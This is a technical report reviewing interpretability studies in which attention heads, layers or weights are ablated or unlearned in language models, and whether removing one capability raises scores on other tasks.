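# When removing one learned capability improves a different one

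## What does it mean to remove a capability, and what counts as an improvement elsewhere?

In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) switched off at most three of the 576 attention heads in SmolLM3, a small language model, without retraining the model. Its accuracy on arithmetic problems rose by 13 percentage points.

Researchers often disable part of a trained neural network, see what the network can no longer do, and infer what that part contributed. Developers also remove knowledge or abilities from models because of privacy law, copyright disputes, or a wish to keep a model from helping with weapons. Both groups usually expect the model to get worse and want to know by how much and on how many tasks, but occasionally its score on some other task goes up.

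In this report, a capability is a model's ability to do a defined kind of task, measured by its score on test examples. A side benefit is a higher score on a different task that results from removing a capability. If the removal worsens anything other than the targeted capability, that is collateral damage.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a probability for every possible next token. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running internal state the residual stream. At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added. It does no processing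 of its own, but all communication between layers goes through it.

Attention heads and MLP layers both add to the sum. Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives the example of the word "bank", which starts out ambiguous until attention heads settle its meaning by bringing in information from nearby words such as "mud" and "fish". The heads in a layer work in parallel, and each adds its result to the stream independently. MLP layers, which hold more than two thirds of a language model's weights, process each position separately. They combine what the heads have brought in and supply stored facts. For example, once the stream represents the Golden Gate Bridge, an MLP layer can add that the bridge is in San Francisco.

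Some methods remove a capability by changing the model's weights, and others change only its activations. Weights are the numbers set during training, and they stay fixed while the model is in use. Activations are the numbers the model computes from a particular input, so they vary from one input to the next.

Researchers commonly suppose that a model represents a feature, such as "furry" or "written in French", as a direction in the space of activations. In superposition, a model represents more features than that space has dimensions, so some of the directions must overlap. Beckmann and Queloz treat superposition as a working hypothesis that may turn out to be wrong. Interference occurs when one feature or skill harms another because they share weights or internal directions. If the directions for "cat" and "contract law" overlap, a text about cats also produces a faint signal for contract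 law.

### Ways of taking something out

The simplest method is zero ablation, which sets a component's output to zero while the model runs. Since the residual stream is a sum, zeroing a head deletes one term from it. The weights don't change, so switching the head back on restores the original model.

Setting a component's output to zero can disturb later layers even if the output carried nothing useful, because those layers developed with it present. For this reason, *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes zero ablation as more aggressive than mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of texts. The average resembles the output's usual values, so later components are less likely to receive input unlike anything in training.

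Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output can do harm. Deletion removes information about the input. What they call spoofing occurs when the replacement value carries information of its own, which may be false or may clash with the rest. Suppose a model has only two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. If that component's information is deleted, a sensible model would give each answer a probability of one half. If the component's output is instead replaced with its value for the other input, the model gives the wrong answer a probability of one.

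Li and Janson's remedy, optimal ablation, holds the component at the constant that does the least harm. Let M(x) be the intact model's prediction on input x, and M(x, a) its prediction with the component held at the value a. The optimal constant a* minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x)) over the task's inputs, where L measures how far apart two predictions are. A constant carries no information about x, so this removes everything the component conveyed about the input. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less harm. Zero and the mean are themselves constants, and the expected harm from a randomly drawn value is an average over constants, which cannot be lower than the minimum. In practice, they start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent.

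The choice of replacement value makes a large difference to the measured loss. One test used a task in which GPT-2 small, an early language model, has to work out which of two people in a sentence receives an object. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation and 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation. Most of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation therefore came from the harm done by inserting a zero. An inserted value could also improve performance. If a gain appeared when a head's output was set to zero but vanished when it was set to its average, the gain would be hard to attribute to the missing information.

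Projection is more precise than silencing a whole component because it subtracts from an activation vector h only the part that lies along a chosen direction. For a direction v of length one, h becomes h − (h·v)v. The part of h at right angles to v doesn't change, and neither do the model's weights. The hard part is choosing the directions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, compare three ways of doing so. Mean projection takes the average activation for each class of word and subtracts the average for all the others, which gives one direction per class. Iterative nullspace projection trains a classifier to detect the unwanted property, projects out the directions it used, and repeats, often removing hundreds of directions. The third method, introduced in *LEACE* (2023), provably removes every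 linear trace of the property, though nonlinear traces can remain.

Other methods change the weights. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) split weight matrices into components and ranked them by loss curvature (how fast the model's error grows as its weights move in a given direction). They then deleted the components with low curvature and left the rest unchanged. The model got worse at arithmetic and recalling facts, but its logical reasoning held up.

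In *SCALPEL*, Fu, Duan and Cai (2026) train a small addition to the weights of Llama-3.2-1B until the model assigns a right and a wrong answer the same probability, and they penalise any effect the addition has on ordinary text. The original weights remain frozen. The resulting model has lost the use of a skill on the kind of question the training covered, but not necessarily everything that produced the skill.

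The same doubt applies to much of what is called unlearning. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word for cases where the updated model is approximately indistinguishable from one trained from scratch without the data to be forgotten. Many methods given that name aim at something else. They lower the probability of certain answers, scramble the activations that certain questions produce, overwrite a fact with a different one, or train the model to refuse. Rewording the question or training the model a little further often brings the "forgotten" material back. In such cases the capability is only suppressed, meaning that it no longer shows but what produces it remains in the model. If a skill is only suppressed, an improvement elsewhere is very unlikely to come from space freed in the model.

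Leaving the data out before training is the cleanest way to remove a capability, but it takes the most compute because it requires a whole new training run. Even then, the model may still have the capability. Yoon and colleagues point out that the same information may occur in other documents, so a model that never saw F may still be able to answer questions about it. Training is also partly random, so a difference between two separately trained models may not come from the missing data.

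### A component is not a capability

There is respectable evidence that a skill such as arithmetic comes close to being located in particular attention heads. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that zeroing as few as five heads could degrade performance on one skill, such as mathematics, by up to 60% while leaving unrelated tasks largely intact.

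But Bair and colleagues also found, in the same experiments, that performance was poor when they kept the task-specific heads and silenced most of the others, so the five heads are necessary for the skill but not sufficient. They also found heads whose removal damages many skills at once, which they call universal heads. Beckmann and Queloz explain that this is possible because the weights of a single head can carry out several distinct operations, depending on which features the input contains.

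A model can also keep part of a skill after losing the heads most visibly associated with it. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tested this on induction heads, which attend to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and so help a model continue a repeated pattern. Ablating the five strongest induction heads in each model removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the measured skill. The lowest figure came from GPT-2-large, one of the larger models. In Pythia-2.8B, 443 of the 1,024 heads were involved, and ablating all 443 removed 97.1% of the skill.

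Fu and colleagues conclude that the component is the wrong unit, and that a capability corresponds to small changes spread over many layers. That conclusion goes further than necessary, since the five-head results are real and how concentrated a skill is may well differ between skills and models. But it does follow that only scores, and never a list of disabled parts, can establish which capability is gone.

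### Four conditions for a side benefit

A rise in performance on one task is a side benefit of removing another capability if:

1. the score on the removed capability falls;
2. the score on the other task rises, judged against the correct answers;
3. the rise appears on held-out examples, which played no part in choosing what to remove;
4. a random removal of equal size does not produce it.

In an invented case that satisfies all of them, a researcher disables ten heads thought to serve French translation, then disables ten randomly chosen heads in a fresh copy of the model. Each score comes from 1,000 held-out questions.

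| Skill | Intact model | "French" heads off | Random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| French translation | 80% | 35% | 78% |
| Arithmetic | 60% | 66% | 59% |

If French had stayed at 79%, arithmetic would still have improved, but there would be no reason to attribute the improvement to losing French. The SmolLM3 result is in roughly this position. Removing attention heads improved performance, but Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their ablations do not show what those heads computed, so the removed capability is still unidentified.

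The clause about correct answers matters because much research on model internals uses a different measure. Li and Janson, following common practice, score an ablated model by how closely it reproduces the intact model's predictions. The intact model is therefore perfect by definition, and an ablated model that corrects one of its mistakes scores worse, so the measure can't detect side benefits. They chose it because they want to explain what the model does, including its errors. They note that part of a model can outperform the whole on a given task when scored against true answers, if the whole model gives up some performance on that task to do better elsewhere.

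Measuring a gain on held-out examples guards against chance, because anyone who tries hundreds of heads on the same questions will find a few that seem to help. Nguyen and colleagues therefore chose their arithmetic heads on 2,000 problems and measured the gain on 1,000 others. Sample size also matters. Fu and colleagues check for damage on 24 tasks with about 50 examples each, so a single answer moves a task's score by about two points. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found that erasing part-of-speech information with LEACE improved the prediction of adpositions (words like "in" and "of") by 8.7 points. Their percentages are consistent with a sample as small as 23 words, in which case the gain would be two more words predicted correctly.

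Their study also provides the best argument for the random control. BERT, the language model they used, predicted words with 94.12% accuracy. Using iterative nullspace projection to remove information about grammatical relations lowered accuracy to 8.74%, but removing the same number of random directions instead lowered it to 4.67%. The method removed so much that the choice of directions hardly mattered, so the first drop does not show that BERT depends on grammar. With mean projection, which removed only 41 directions, accuracy was 79.49% without the grammatical directions and 93.98% without random ones, so the inference that BERT depends on grammar is sound. A gain needs the same check, because disturbing a model in some general way might also raise a score.

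A single random control is weak evidence, so researchers usually use several. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compares each set of ablated heads with five random sets that exclude the heads under study. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) uses ten random directions for every concept in every model. Projecting out the concept's own direction reduced the separation between examples with and without the concept by 66.3% on average, while projecting out random directions had only the tiny effect expected by chance.

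A control set of heads should match the removed set in layers as well as size, because heads in different layers do different work. This is sometimes impossible without reusing some of the removed heads. In Pythia-2.8B, the 443 induction-related heads make up more than half of the heads in each of 17 layers, so a control matched layer by layer had to reuse 222 of them. Removing that control set destroyed 90.5% of the skill. Removing an equal number of heads drawn only from the rest destroyed 2.9%, but those heads are mostly in other layers, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the layers.

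## Does switching off attention heads or layers improve particular tasks?

Researchers began switching off attention heads one at a time to find out how many a model needs. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, tested a model that translates English into French. They measured quality in BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one, and the intact model scored 36.05. Of the 96 heads that process the English sentence, only eight made a statistically significant difference when removed (p < 0.01). Four of those eight removals raised the score, by at most 0.24. About one head in 96 would pass that threshold by chance, so some of the four gains are probably real, though tiny. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed 38 of the 48 equivalent heads from an English–Russian model and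 lost only 0.15 BLEU. They kept training the model as they removed heads, so the remaining ones could adapt. The heads that lasted longest had recognisable functions, such as attending to a neighbouring word or linking a verb to its subject.

Both papers are mainly about heads that a model can do without. Later researchers looked for a more surprising kind, heads that make a model worse at a task.

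### A search through every head

Nguyen and colleagues, whose SmolLM3 result opened this report, searched three models of about three billion weights each. Their benchmarks were arithmetic problems, MBPP (short programming problems), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text).

The researchers first zero each head on its own and score the model on a discovery set, which has 2,000 questions for most tasks and 374 for MBPP. They then take the ten heads whose removal helped most, test every pair and triple of them, and choose the best set of one, two or three heads. For SmolLM3, this means testing 576 single heads, 45 pairs and 120 triples, or 741 candidates in total. Finally, they score the chosen set on test questions that were not used in the search.

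Fresh questions remove the bias that comes from picking the best of so many candidates, but the score still depends on which questions happened to be in the test. The standard error measures how far a gain typically strays from its true value for that reason. If the intact model answers a share p of n questions correctly and the ablated model a share q, a cautious estimate is

√[(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / n].

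For SmolLM3's arithmetic, this is √[(0.704 × 0.296 + 0.835 × 0.165) / 1,000], or 1.9 percentage points. The last column of the table shows this value for all twelve results, calculated with the same formula.

| Model | Task | Test questions | Intact | Heads off | Gain (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | Arithmetic | 1,000 | 70.40% | 83.50% | 13.10 | 1.9 |
| SmolLM3 | BoolQ | 3,270 | 82.57% | 84.92% | 2.35 | 0.9 |
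| SmolLM3 | HellaSwag | 10,042 | 75.75% | 77.05% | 1.29 | 0.6 |
| SmolLM3 | MBPP | 500 | 50.40% | 52.00% | 1.60 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Arithmetic | 1,000 | 89.50% | 90.90% | 1.40 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | BoolQ | 3,270 | 80.21% | 82.35% | 2.14 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HellaSwag | 10,042 | 75.02% | 76.66% | 1.63 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MBPP | 500 | 60.40% | 62.20% | 1.80 | 3.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Arithmetic | 1,000 | 68.00% | 74.30% | 6.30 | 2.0 |
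| Llama-3.2-3B | BoolQ | 3,270 | 78.72% | 81.25% | 2.54 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HellaSwag | 10,042 | 71.64% | 73.78% | 2.14 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MBPP | 500 | 47.80% | 53.00% | 5.20 | 3.2 |

SmolLM3's arithmetic gain is seven times its standard error and Llama's is three times, so chance is unlikely to explain either. The gains on BoolQ and HellaSwag are only one to three points, but those tests have thousands of questions, and all six gains exceed two standard errors. In total, eight of the twelve results exceed two standard errors, when fewer than one would do so by chance on average.

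The other four are Qwen's arithmetic gain and all three coding gains. SmolLM3's improvement on MBPP is eight more problems out of 500, half its standard error. However, the formula overstates the standard error here because it treats the two scores as if they came from different questions. Both versions of the model answered the same questions, and switching off three heads probably left most answers unchanged. If b answers went from wrong to right and c from right to wrong, the net gain is b − c and its standard error is roughly √(b + c). Llama's gain of 26 coding problems is at least two standard errors if no more than 169 of the 500 answers changed, which seems likely. SmolLM3's gain of eight reaches two standard errors only if no more than 16 changed. The search counts the right answers that each removal makes wrong, but the published table has only the net gains, so the smaller coding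 gains remain individually unproven.

The results are stronger taken together. All twelve gains are positive, which would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of happening if each were independently as likely to be negative as positive.

### Random heads and unstable heads

Nguyen and colleagues compared each ablated model with the intact one, not with a model missing three random heads. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a random control, on code-completion tasks. It ranks heads by SHAP value, a standard estimate of how much each component contributes to an outcome, and scores each removal by the number of wrong predictions it corrects minus the number of right ones it spoils. Zeroing a few heads with extreme values produced a net gain, but zeroing more of them made performance collapse. Zeroing random heads, or heads with values near zero, led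 to a gradual decline. At least in this setting, it mattered which heads were removed, though the size of the gain and the point of collapse varied considerably from task to task.

Whether a head is harmful may depend on which other heads are on. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) gave every head in four Llama 3 models a scaling factor between 0 and 1 for its output. They adjusted all the factors together to improve the model's predictions on a task, once with a slight push towards 1 and once towards 0. A head helps with the task if its factor stays near 1 despite the push towards 0, and they call it "interfering" if its factor stays near 0 despite the push towards 1. As expected, switching off interfering heads raised the probability the model gave to the right answer.

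They repeated the procedure from ten random starting points and seldom found the same interfering heads. Depending on the model and the task, between 14% and 59% of heads interfered in at least one run, but at most 1.3% did so in all ten. For mathematics in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, which Nguyen and colleagues also used, the share that interfered in all ten runs was 0.1%, or about one head in 672. A model seems to contain many overlapping sets of heads that can each perform the task, and a head that interferes with one set may belong to another.

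This makes it risky to call a head "the one that hurts arithmetic", though it doesn't undermine the held-out gains, which were measured for exact sets of heads. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established whether a different discovery sample would lead to the same heads, and that their first stage can discard heads that help only in combination.

### Switching off a whole layer's attention

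In *Do All Individual Layers Help?*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) switched off all the attention in one layer at a time, only in the language part of vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Setting a layer's attention weights to zero stops its heads from adding anything to the residual stream but leaves its MLP working. Zeroing an MLP instead severely harmed performance in the early layers and the last one, and brought no significant gain in the middle layers.

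LLaVA-Next, one of the models tested, has 32 layers. On MMMU, a benchmark that covers 30 academic subjects, 54.1% of tasks had at least one layer that, when zeroed, improved the model's performance by more than 5%. For Qwen-VL the share was 75.6%. These are the paper's most striking figures, but they are weak evidence because the best of many layers was chosen for each task and scored on the same questions used to choose it.

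When many layers are tested on a small task, zeroing one of them can appear to help by chance. Suppose a task has 40 questions, no layer harms performance on it, and zeroing any layer changes four answers, each equally likely to become right or wrong. Zeroing a given layer then has a 1 in 16 chance of turning all four from wrong to right, which raises the score by 10 points. Across 32 layers, the chance of at least one such gain is 1 − (15/16)³², or 87%. This calculation treats the layers as independent, but zeroing different layers probably changes many of the same borderline answers. Even with 12 independent tries, the chance would be 54%.

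To address the worry about artefacts, Liu and colleagues also tried uniform scaling, which sets every attention weight in a layer to the same value, so that the layer merely averages over all positions in the text. They plotted accuracy under zeroing against accuracy under uniform scaling, with one point for each combination of task and layer, and found a strong correlation on all six benchmarks. But they correlated the accuracies, not the changes in accuracy. An easy task gets a high score under either intervention, whichever layer they pick, and a hard task gets a low one. That alone would produce a strong correlation, even if the two interventions never identified the same layers as harmful.

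Their task-layer interaction vector does use the changes. For a task T and a model with L layers, it is a list of L numbers, of which the i-th is

vᵢ = (accuracy on T with layer i switched off) − (accuracy on T with the intact model).

A positive entry in a task's vector marks a layer that seems to hurt the task. Liu and colleagues computed these vectors for nearly 100 tasks, correlated them, and grouped tasks with similar vectors. One of the seven groups contains arithmetic reasoning, algebraic reasoning, geometry and mathematical word problems. Noise alone would be unlikely to group these tasks unless they share questions, so the grouping is better evidence than the percentages that layers affect related tasks in related ways. But the groups also mix tasks that seem unrelated. The mathematical group includes "Cities" and "Informational texts", and another group combines image emotion with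 magnets, plant reproduction and public health.

### TaLo, a test on fresh questions

The fairest test in the paper is TaLo (Task-Adaptive Layer Knockout), which picks a layer using one set of questions and measures the gain on others. It takes 10, 15 or 20 questions with known answers, switches off each layer in turn, and selects the layer whose removal helps most. Ties are likely with so few questions, so TaLo adds more questions to break them and, if that fails, selects the deepest tied layer. It then leaves the chosen layer's attention off for the rest of the task.

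| Model | Tasks | Mean gain, 10 questions | Mean gain, 15 questions | Mean gain, 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next (8B) | 10 | +3.91 | +5.36 | +2.74 |
| Qwen2-VL (2B) | 10 | +1.67 | +1.39 | −0.34 |
| InternVL2 (26B) | 8 | +3.16 | +2.43 | not reported |

LLaVA-Next improved in 27 of its 30 results. Qwen-VL improved in 12, got worse in 13 and stayed the same in five, which is about what we would expect from a method that has no overall benefit.

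Liu and colleagues didn't choose the ten tasks at random. They had seen from their charts that some tasks have no harmful layer to remove, so they concentrated on tasks where the models did poorly. That is reasonable for showing that the effect can occur, but it makes the averages, even LLaVA-Next's, a poor guide to how common the effect is. When they ran TaLo on all six categories of one benchmark, MMStar, LLaVA-Next's mean gain was 0.32 points. Uniform scaling instead of zeroing gave a mean loss of 0.53 points. The two interventions also had opposite effects on some categories. For example, zeroing raised the score for reasoning about objects in an image by 3.8 points, while uniform scaling lowered it by 2.8.

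The largest gain in the paper's main results is 16.6 points, for Qwen-VL on a task called Maps. The percentages fit a test of 42 questions, so the gain is seven more correct answers. TaLo achieved it when it used 15 questions to choose which layer to switch off. With 10 questions the gain was one answer, and with 20 there was none. The model's score on Maps with no layer switched off also changed, from 12 correct answers in the 15-question run to seven in the 20-question run. LLaVA-Next's best result, 10.4 points on Physical Geography, is three more correct answers out of about 29, and neither model's result is good evidence of a harmful layer.

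However, ten or twenty questions are too few to find harmful layers reliably, so TaLo could easily miss real ones. When Liu and colleagues redrew the selection questions 50 times for two tasks, mathematics and reasoning about objects, TaLo kept choosing from the same few layers, which is some reason to think those layers matter. We can say only that the effect probably exists in LLaVA-Next for some tasks, and nobody yet knows how many.

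### Removing layers with larger samples

*TELL-TALE* (Naim, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) used 500 to 1,500 questions, instead of 10 to 20, to choose which layers to remove, and it removed whole layers, including the MLP. Its method, TALE, tests the model with each layer removed in turn, drops the layer whose removal gives the highest accuracy, and repeats this with the remaining layers. It stops when accuracy falls too far below the intact model's.

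Their biggest gain came from removing a single layer, which raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 39% to 59% on GSM8K-Hard, a set of school mathematics problems with more than five premises each. That gain is too large to come from simply picking the best result out of 32 layers. With 500 questions and a starting score of 39%, the standard error is about 3 points, so if removing a layer made no real difference, the best of the 32 would still appear to help by about 6 points on average. Selection could produce the 1.6-point gain they report for the same model on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, unless the questions used for the final score were separate from those used to choose the layers.

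Another possible explanation for the jump on GSM8K-Hard is that the pruned model kept to the required answer format more often, which would raise its score without any improvement in its mathematics. Naim and colleagues score word problems by asking the model to write its answer in a fixed format and extracting it from there. They also used a scoring method that avoids this problem by comparing the probabilities of the listed options, but it works only for multiple-choice questions.

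TALE's results also show that harmful layers differ from merely redundant ones. When Naim and colleagues guided the search by the similarity of a layer's internal representations, a common sign of redundancy, the search dropped two layers and accuracy on ARC-Easy, an easier set of science questions, fell from 79.5% to 58.5%. Guiding it by perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, led to similar losses. Only the search guided by accuracy on the task itself found layers whose removal improved that accuracy.

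TALE's results don't fit easily with those of Liu and colleagues, who found that switching off a second layer rarely helped and switching off an MLP never helped significantly. With TALE, performance often kept improving over several steps, each of which removed an MLP. The studies differ in their models, tasks and sample sizes, so it is hard to know which difference is responsible.

### Pruned variants for mathematical reasoning

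In *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025) switched off single heads in four models, testing every head in four layers. They scored each variant on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems in seven subjects. A few heads were vital. Without one head in the first layer, two of the models dropped to near zero, and a third fell from 97% to 36% in algebra. Other removals seemed to help. In the paper's leading example, removing a head from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B raised its score in counting and probability from 63% to 79%.

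The best-of-32 problem applies here too. The scores are consistent with a 38-question test in that subject, which would make the gain six answers. If removing a head changed six answers, each equally likely to get better or worse, all six would get better once in 64 tries on average. The researchers tried 48 heads, so the chance of seeing this at least once would be 53%. The paper also reports that pruning gives positive gains across all four models, but it defines the gain for each subject and layer as the best score after removing one head minus the intact model's score, which will almost never be negative.

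The second half of the paper gives stronger evidence because it uses separate test problems. The researchers trained a system, SPRINT, on 1,500 problems to predict which heads to switch off for a given question. SPRINT picks N heads and switches them off one at a time to get N answers. A question counts as solved if any answer is correct. For nearly every N, SPRINT did better than both sampling N answers from the intact model and switching off N random heads, with the largest margins when N was four or less.

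Under this scoring rule, several variants that make different mistakes will solve more questions between them than several copies that make the same mistakes, even if no variant is better than the intact model. Only the N = 1 case tests whether a removal itself helps. SPRINT did well there too, but it chose different heads for different questions, so the result supports the claim that some head interferes with a given question, not that one particular head interferes with mathematics in general.

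### What the harmful parts were for

The gains that hold up are good evidence that particular heads and layers hurt performance on particular tasks. They can't yet be called side benefits, because these studies don't establish which capability, if any, the removed parts served. Nguyen and colleagues report at most how SmolLM3 does on arithmetic without its three chosen heads, not how the altered model does on BoolQ, HellaSwag or MBPP. The heads may serve another skill, which is now worse, or they may serve none and merely add noise. They may also sustain a habit, such as explaining an answer before giving it, that is useful in conversation but lowers scores on a test that requires a number.

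Nguyen and colleagues prove that training on two conflicting tasks can produce a head that helps one and hurts the other. But the proof concerns a much simplified model, and they say explicitly that it doesn't identify the cause of the gains in real models. Other researchers started with a hypothesis about what certain heads do, and pruned those they suspected of causing conflicts between a model's memory and its input text, or interference between languages.

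Of the studies here, Liu and colleagues' data come closest to an answer. They think each layer settles into a compromise between all the tasks it was trained on, so a layer that helps on average can hurt a particular task. If so, switching off that layer should make other tasks worse, and their charts do show some tasks getting worse and others improving. To find out what a layer is for, one would take its entry from every task's interaction vector, list the tasks that get much worse without it, and test on new questions whether those tasks share a skill. Liu and colleagues use the vectors to compare tasks but don't do this analysis.

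## When a named ability or subject is removed, does the rest get better?

The searches for harmful heads and layers found parts whose removal improved performance, but they didn't identify what the model lost. A more direct test is to choose a capability, remove it, and measure everything else. If capabilities compete for a model's limited capacity, removing one should help others. They might improve immediately, or only after further training uses the freed capacity.

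### Twenty-four removals from one small model

SCALPEL, the method of Fu and colleagues, trains a small correction to a model's weights until right and wrong answers to one task's questions are about equally probable. For each edited weight matrix, the correction is (α/r)BA, where α sets the correction's size, B and A are thin matrices, and r is the rank. Because r is 2, the correction can change the matrix's output along only two directions.

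The researchers did this separately for 24 tasks in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They measured accuracy on the removed task as the share of questions for which the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. They also measured perplexity and "overall capability", which is the average accuracy on about 50 new questions from each of the 24 tasks. The intact model had a perplexity of 11.12 and an overall capability of 0.497. The table shows eight of the removals.

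| Removed capability | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Perplexity after | Change in overall capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 66.7% | 54.5% | 11.46 | +0.031 |
| Mathematical computation | 100% | 0% | 11.11 | +0.019 |
| Translation | 82.5% | 57.5% | 11.05 | +0.016 |
| Critical thinking | 46.0% | 26.0% | 12.43 | +0.014 |
| Moral reasoning | 94.4% | 19.4% | 11.21 | −0.017 |
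| Language generation | 100% | 77.8% | 50.60 | −0.083 |
| Dialogue | 82.5% | 0% | 13.56 | −0.084 |
| Common sense reasoning | 94.9% | 56.4% | 12.42 | −0.118 |

Overall capability rose after eight of the 24 edits and fell after sixteen, with an average change of −0.025. One of the eight rises followed a failed edit, which raised accuracy on its target, spatial reasoning, from 72.5% to 75%. Another followed the removal of analogical reasoning, after which the model gave only about two fewer correct answers on a test of a few dozen questions. In the other six cases, the model clearly got worse at the target and better overall.

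Those six gains are small for a test of about 1,200 questions. With a score near one half, the cautious formula used earlier gives a standard error of 0.020, so the largest gain, 0.031, is about 1.5 standard errors. Even if no removal had any effect, the best of 24 results would typically be about two standard errors above zero.

Other runs by Fu and colleagues give more reason for doubt. They removed translation again with corrections of rank 1, 2, 4 and 8, apparently from the same model, since its scores before the edit match. Overall capability fell every time, by 0.01 to 0.03. Two removals of common sense reasoning cut accuracy on it by similar amounts, 36 and 38.5 points, but overall capability fell by 0.03 in one and 0.118 in the other, a difference larger than any gain in the table. When they removed common sense reasoning from five other models, overall capability rose by 0.01 in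 one and didn't change in the rest.

The losses seem to come mostly from removals that also damaged the model's handling of ordinary text, as measured by perplexity. Nine removals raised perplexity by more than one point. Overall capability fell after eight of them, and the average change across the nine was −0.058. The other fifteen removals left the model's handling of ordinary text nearly intact. Capability rose after seven of these and fell after eight, with an average change of −0.005, so they seem to have had no consistent effect on the rest of the model.

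The edit targeting mathematics cut accuracy on that subject from 100% to zero, and the overall score rose even though it includes mathematics questions. A model that could not tell right answers from wrong ones would score about 50% on this measure. To score zero, it must choose the wrong answer every time, which requires distinguishing it from the right one. The edit seems to have reversed the model's choices without erasing the skill, so freed capacity is an unlikely explanation for the gain.

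### Ten abilities and ten benchmarks

Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, removed abilities to find out which ones common benchmarks test. They defined ten, including deductive reasoning, long-term knowledge and temporal reasoning, and had a language model write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. Then they estimated how much each weight θⱼ in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct matters to an ability by computing

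Iⱼ = |(∂L/∂θⱼ) · θⱼ|,

where L is the model's error on that ability's questions. This approximates how much the error would change if the weight were zero. For each ability, they set the top 1.024% of MLP weights to zero and ran the damaged model on ten benchmarks.

Their Ability Impact Score expresses the loss as a share of the model's original advantage over guessing:

AIS = (P − P′) / (P − P_chance),

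where P is the intact model's score and P′ the damaged model's. If a model falls from 65% to 61% on a test with four options per question, its score is 4/40, or 0.1. A negative score means that the model did better without the ability.

Of the 100 combinations of ability and benchmark, 95 have positive scores. The five negative scores are all on LogiQA and WinoGrande. On LogiQA, a test of reasoning from a short passage, the scores were −0.0098 for removing long-term knowledge, −0.0065 for removing semantic relationships and −0.0031 for removing quantitative reasoning. On WinoGrande, a test of identifying what a pronoun refers to, the score was −0.0016 both for removing semantic relationships and for removing temporal reasoning.

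Kim and colleagues argue that abilities irrelevant to a task can interfere with it. This is plausible for LogiQA, where the answers follow from the passage alone, so a model that draws on outside knowledge might choose an option that is true but doesn't follow. For WinoGrande, they suggest that world knowledge brings back shortcuts that the benchmark's designers tried to eliminate, but removing long-term knowledge made their model worse at WinoGrande (0.0198), which is evidence against this explanation.

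The gains are also too small to support much of an explanation. Kim and colleagues put them at one to two percentage points, but a score of −0.0098 on a test with four options corresponds to at most 0.74 points, even for a model that started out nearly perfect. LogiQA's standard test set has 651 questions, which gives a standard error of about 2.6 points, so even a two-point gain could easily be chance. The published scores may not be reliable either. Removing contextual recall lowered accuracy from 17.9% to 12.0% on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions. The formula gives an impact of 0.33 for that drop, but the published score is 0.088.

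It is also unclear how selectively the method removes an ability. Ten experts matched the questions to the intended abilities 92.2% of the time, which suggests the questions test what they are meant to. But the paper doesn't report the damaged models' scores on those questions or include a control that zeroes random weights. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, removing long-term knowledge did more harm than removing quantitative reasoning (0.091 against 0.060). GSM8K may depend more on knowledge, but the weights chosen for "knowledge" may instead matter to many tasks.

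Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis on two more models and found broadly similar profiles. But they had first rescaled each benchmark's scores to run from zero to one, which hides which scores were negative, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the negative scores recurred.

### Removing the heads a skill depends on

Bair and colleagues have the best data on what usually happens to the rest of a model when one skill is removed. They studied four skills that depend on a few attention heads, in six models, and used much larger tests than SCALPEL's.

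Instead of testing heads one at a time, they switch off many random sets of heads and measure the score each time. If the effects of separate heads roughly add up, the scores follow

y = Φx + ε,

where y lists the scores, Φ records which heads were off in each trial, x is the unknown effect of each head, and ε is everything else, including interactions between heads. They solve for x with a method that sets most of its entries to zero, on the assumption that few heads matter to any one skill. About 100 trials can be enough for a model with 1,024 heads. They then switch off the five heads with the most harmful predicted effect on the skill.

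| Model | Removed skill | Change in skill (points) | Change in general score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Mathematics | −60.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | −40.6 | −1.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Programming | −34.9 | −3.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Swearing | −80.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | Rhyming | −17.4 | −0.6 |

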